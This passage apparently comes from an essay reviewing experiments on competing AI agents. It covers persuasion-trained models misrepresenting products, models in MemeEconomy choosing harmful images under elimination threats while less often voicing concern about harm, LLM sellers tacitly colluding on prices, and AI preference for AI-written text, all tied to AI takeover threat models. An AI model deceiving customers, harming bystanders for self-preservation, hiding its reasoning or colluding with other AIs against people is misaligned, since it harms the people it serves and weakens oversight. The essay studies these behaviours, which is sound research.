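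Most of the increases are small, and some didn't help the model compete. Qwen's pitches became 40 percent more likely to misrepresent the product, but the trained version beat the original in only 50.5 percent of contests. Llama improved more, and real people preferred its new pitches 56 percent of the time.

The experiment fits the worry behind Critch's production web, that competition can gradually turn AIs against the people they serve. Each model could beat its rival only by trying harder to win over the audience, which also counts against the idea that rival AIs would be too busy to bother with humans. AIs would lose that reason to focus on people if they no longer needed customers or voters.

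A newer study, *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), tested ten larger models without retraining them. The models chose which joke images to post in a simulated online community, where they earned points for popularity. Some of the images contained slurs, mocked disabled people or spread false claims. In one version, the models had to reach a target or face elimination.

Under this threat, every model chose harmful images more often, by an average of 15 percentage points. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 39 to 61 percent. It also became less open about what it was doing, mentioning some concern about harm in only 43 percent of its harmful choices, down from 100 percent without the threat. The models behaved this way from the first round, not only after losses.

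The people mocked in the images had no part in the competition, so this is a small example of an AI harming bystanders to survive. But the threat to its own survival may not be the main reason a model chooses a harmful option. When Sakib and colleagues had three models advise a client instead of playing for themselves, the models recommended harmful images even more often.

Agents also did not reliably gain by choosing harmful images. When they competed in tournaments, the more ethical ones finished higher overall. This gives some support to the view that competition might reward good behavior, though Sakib and colleagues set the rewards themselves. They gave harmful images the highest base score in most cases but also a 30 percent chance of removal. A different removal rate could have changed who won.

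### Raising prices together

Pricing experiments test whether AIs would fight each other or cooperate at someone else's expense. Sellers that undercut each other to win customers all lose profit, but if they keep prices high instead, their customers pay more.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses a market in which four sellers each pay 1 to make a product. Ordinary competition leads to a price of 1.33, and each seller earns 0.08 per round. If all four charge 2.05, as a monopoly would, each earns 0.20, while customers pay 54 percent more and the share who buy nothing rises from 2 to 24 percent. But each seller has an incentive to undercut the others, because one that drops its price to 1.50 while the rest stay at 2.05 earns 0.34.

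Language models can avoid undercutting each other even when they can't communicate. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds. The instructions asked them to maximize long-run profit and didn't mention cooperating. The models could see each other's past prices but couldn't exchange messages. They soon charged more than the competitive price, and under one set of instructions their combined profits came close to a monopoly's. Fish and colleagues later got similar results with GPT-5.2.

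The models seem to have set higher prices to avoid a price war. When Fish and colleagues went back to earlier rounds and replaced a model's written plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the model set higher prices. This resembles the bargaining model, in which both sides prefer a deal to a damaging fight, except that here neither side had to propose a deal.

Collusion is easier in some markets than in others. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the number of sellers and how similar they were, using versions of DeepSeek-R1. Patient sellers aimed for long-term profit, while short-sighted ones aimed for immediate profit.

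| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two, one with less data about its rival | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |

If AIs dividing resources behaved like these sellers, humans would be safer with many rivals than with two or three. A gap in ability between the rivals wouldn't help, though, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead and prices stayed almost as high as between equals.

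Some models can act much like a monopoly even when there are four sellers. Lee tested the cheapest models from four companies in 11 combinations, with 20 runs of each. Four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79 percent of the extra profit available from acting as a monopoly, and four copies of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 72 percent. Four copies of a DeepSeek model captured 24 percent, and four copies of GPT-5 nano captured none.

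The GPT-5 nano sellers failed to coordinate, but this didn't help customers, because the sellers' prices drifted even higher than a monopoly's. This suggests that rivals may harm everyone else even when they can't coordinate.

Mixing models from different companies didn't reliably prevent collusion either. Overall, mixed markets were no less collusive than markets where all sellers used the same model, although the market with one seller of each kind was less collusive than average. These results give only limited support to the hope that AIs with different origins would fail to cooperate.

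The pricing experiments are the best evidence from current AIs for the worry that rivals would make deals with each other in ways that harm humans. But holding a price steady is much easier than dividing the world's power plants. Each seller could see immediately whether the others had kept their prices up, and if one cheated, the rest lost some profit but survived. The sellers also had no way to attack each other, so they never had to choose between fighting and making a deal. And the customers were simulated by a formula, so they couldn't complain, bargain or call a regulator.

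Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which telling models not to collude didn't reduce collusion, but an outside enforcement system did. Shoppers who rely on AI assistants can also be harmed without collusion. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), Affonso found that online platforms and sellers can separately learn to exploit the assistants' biases.

### Whether AIs prefer other AIs

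AIs might be more willing to make deals with each other if they preferred AI partners to human ones. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, found some evidence of such a preference. They gave language models two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and one by a language model, and asked them to choose. On average, the models chose the AI-written description more often than human judges did.

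The gap was largest for products. In a reanalysis of the data, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Žatuchin, 2026) reports that the five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for people.

Žatuchin also checked whether each model favored its own writing. Models chose their own text only about 2 percentage points more often than expected, a difference small enough to be chance, so they didn't divide into camps. If AIs carried their preferences in writing into politics, the division would be between AIs and humans, which is where Grace thinks a robbery would be easiest to organize.

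Product descriptions are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. The models were old, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and in the runs that recorded position, a typical model decided about 40 percent of items by the position of the descriptions. Models may also favor AI as a subject. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that giving a job an AI-related title raised the salary that models predicted by about 10 percent. But overrating AI jobs is different from siding with an AI against a person.

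The models in Laurito and colleagues' study also responded to how a description was written, with no sign that who would benefit affected their choices. A person who had an AI write the pitch would presumably have gained the same advantage. The preference for AI-written descriptions could disadvantage people who write their own when AIs choose whom to buy from or hire, but it doesn't show that AIs would side with each other in a conflict over land or electricity.
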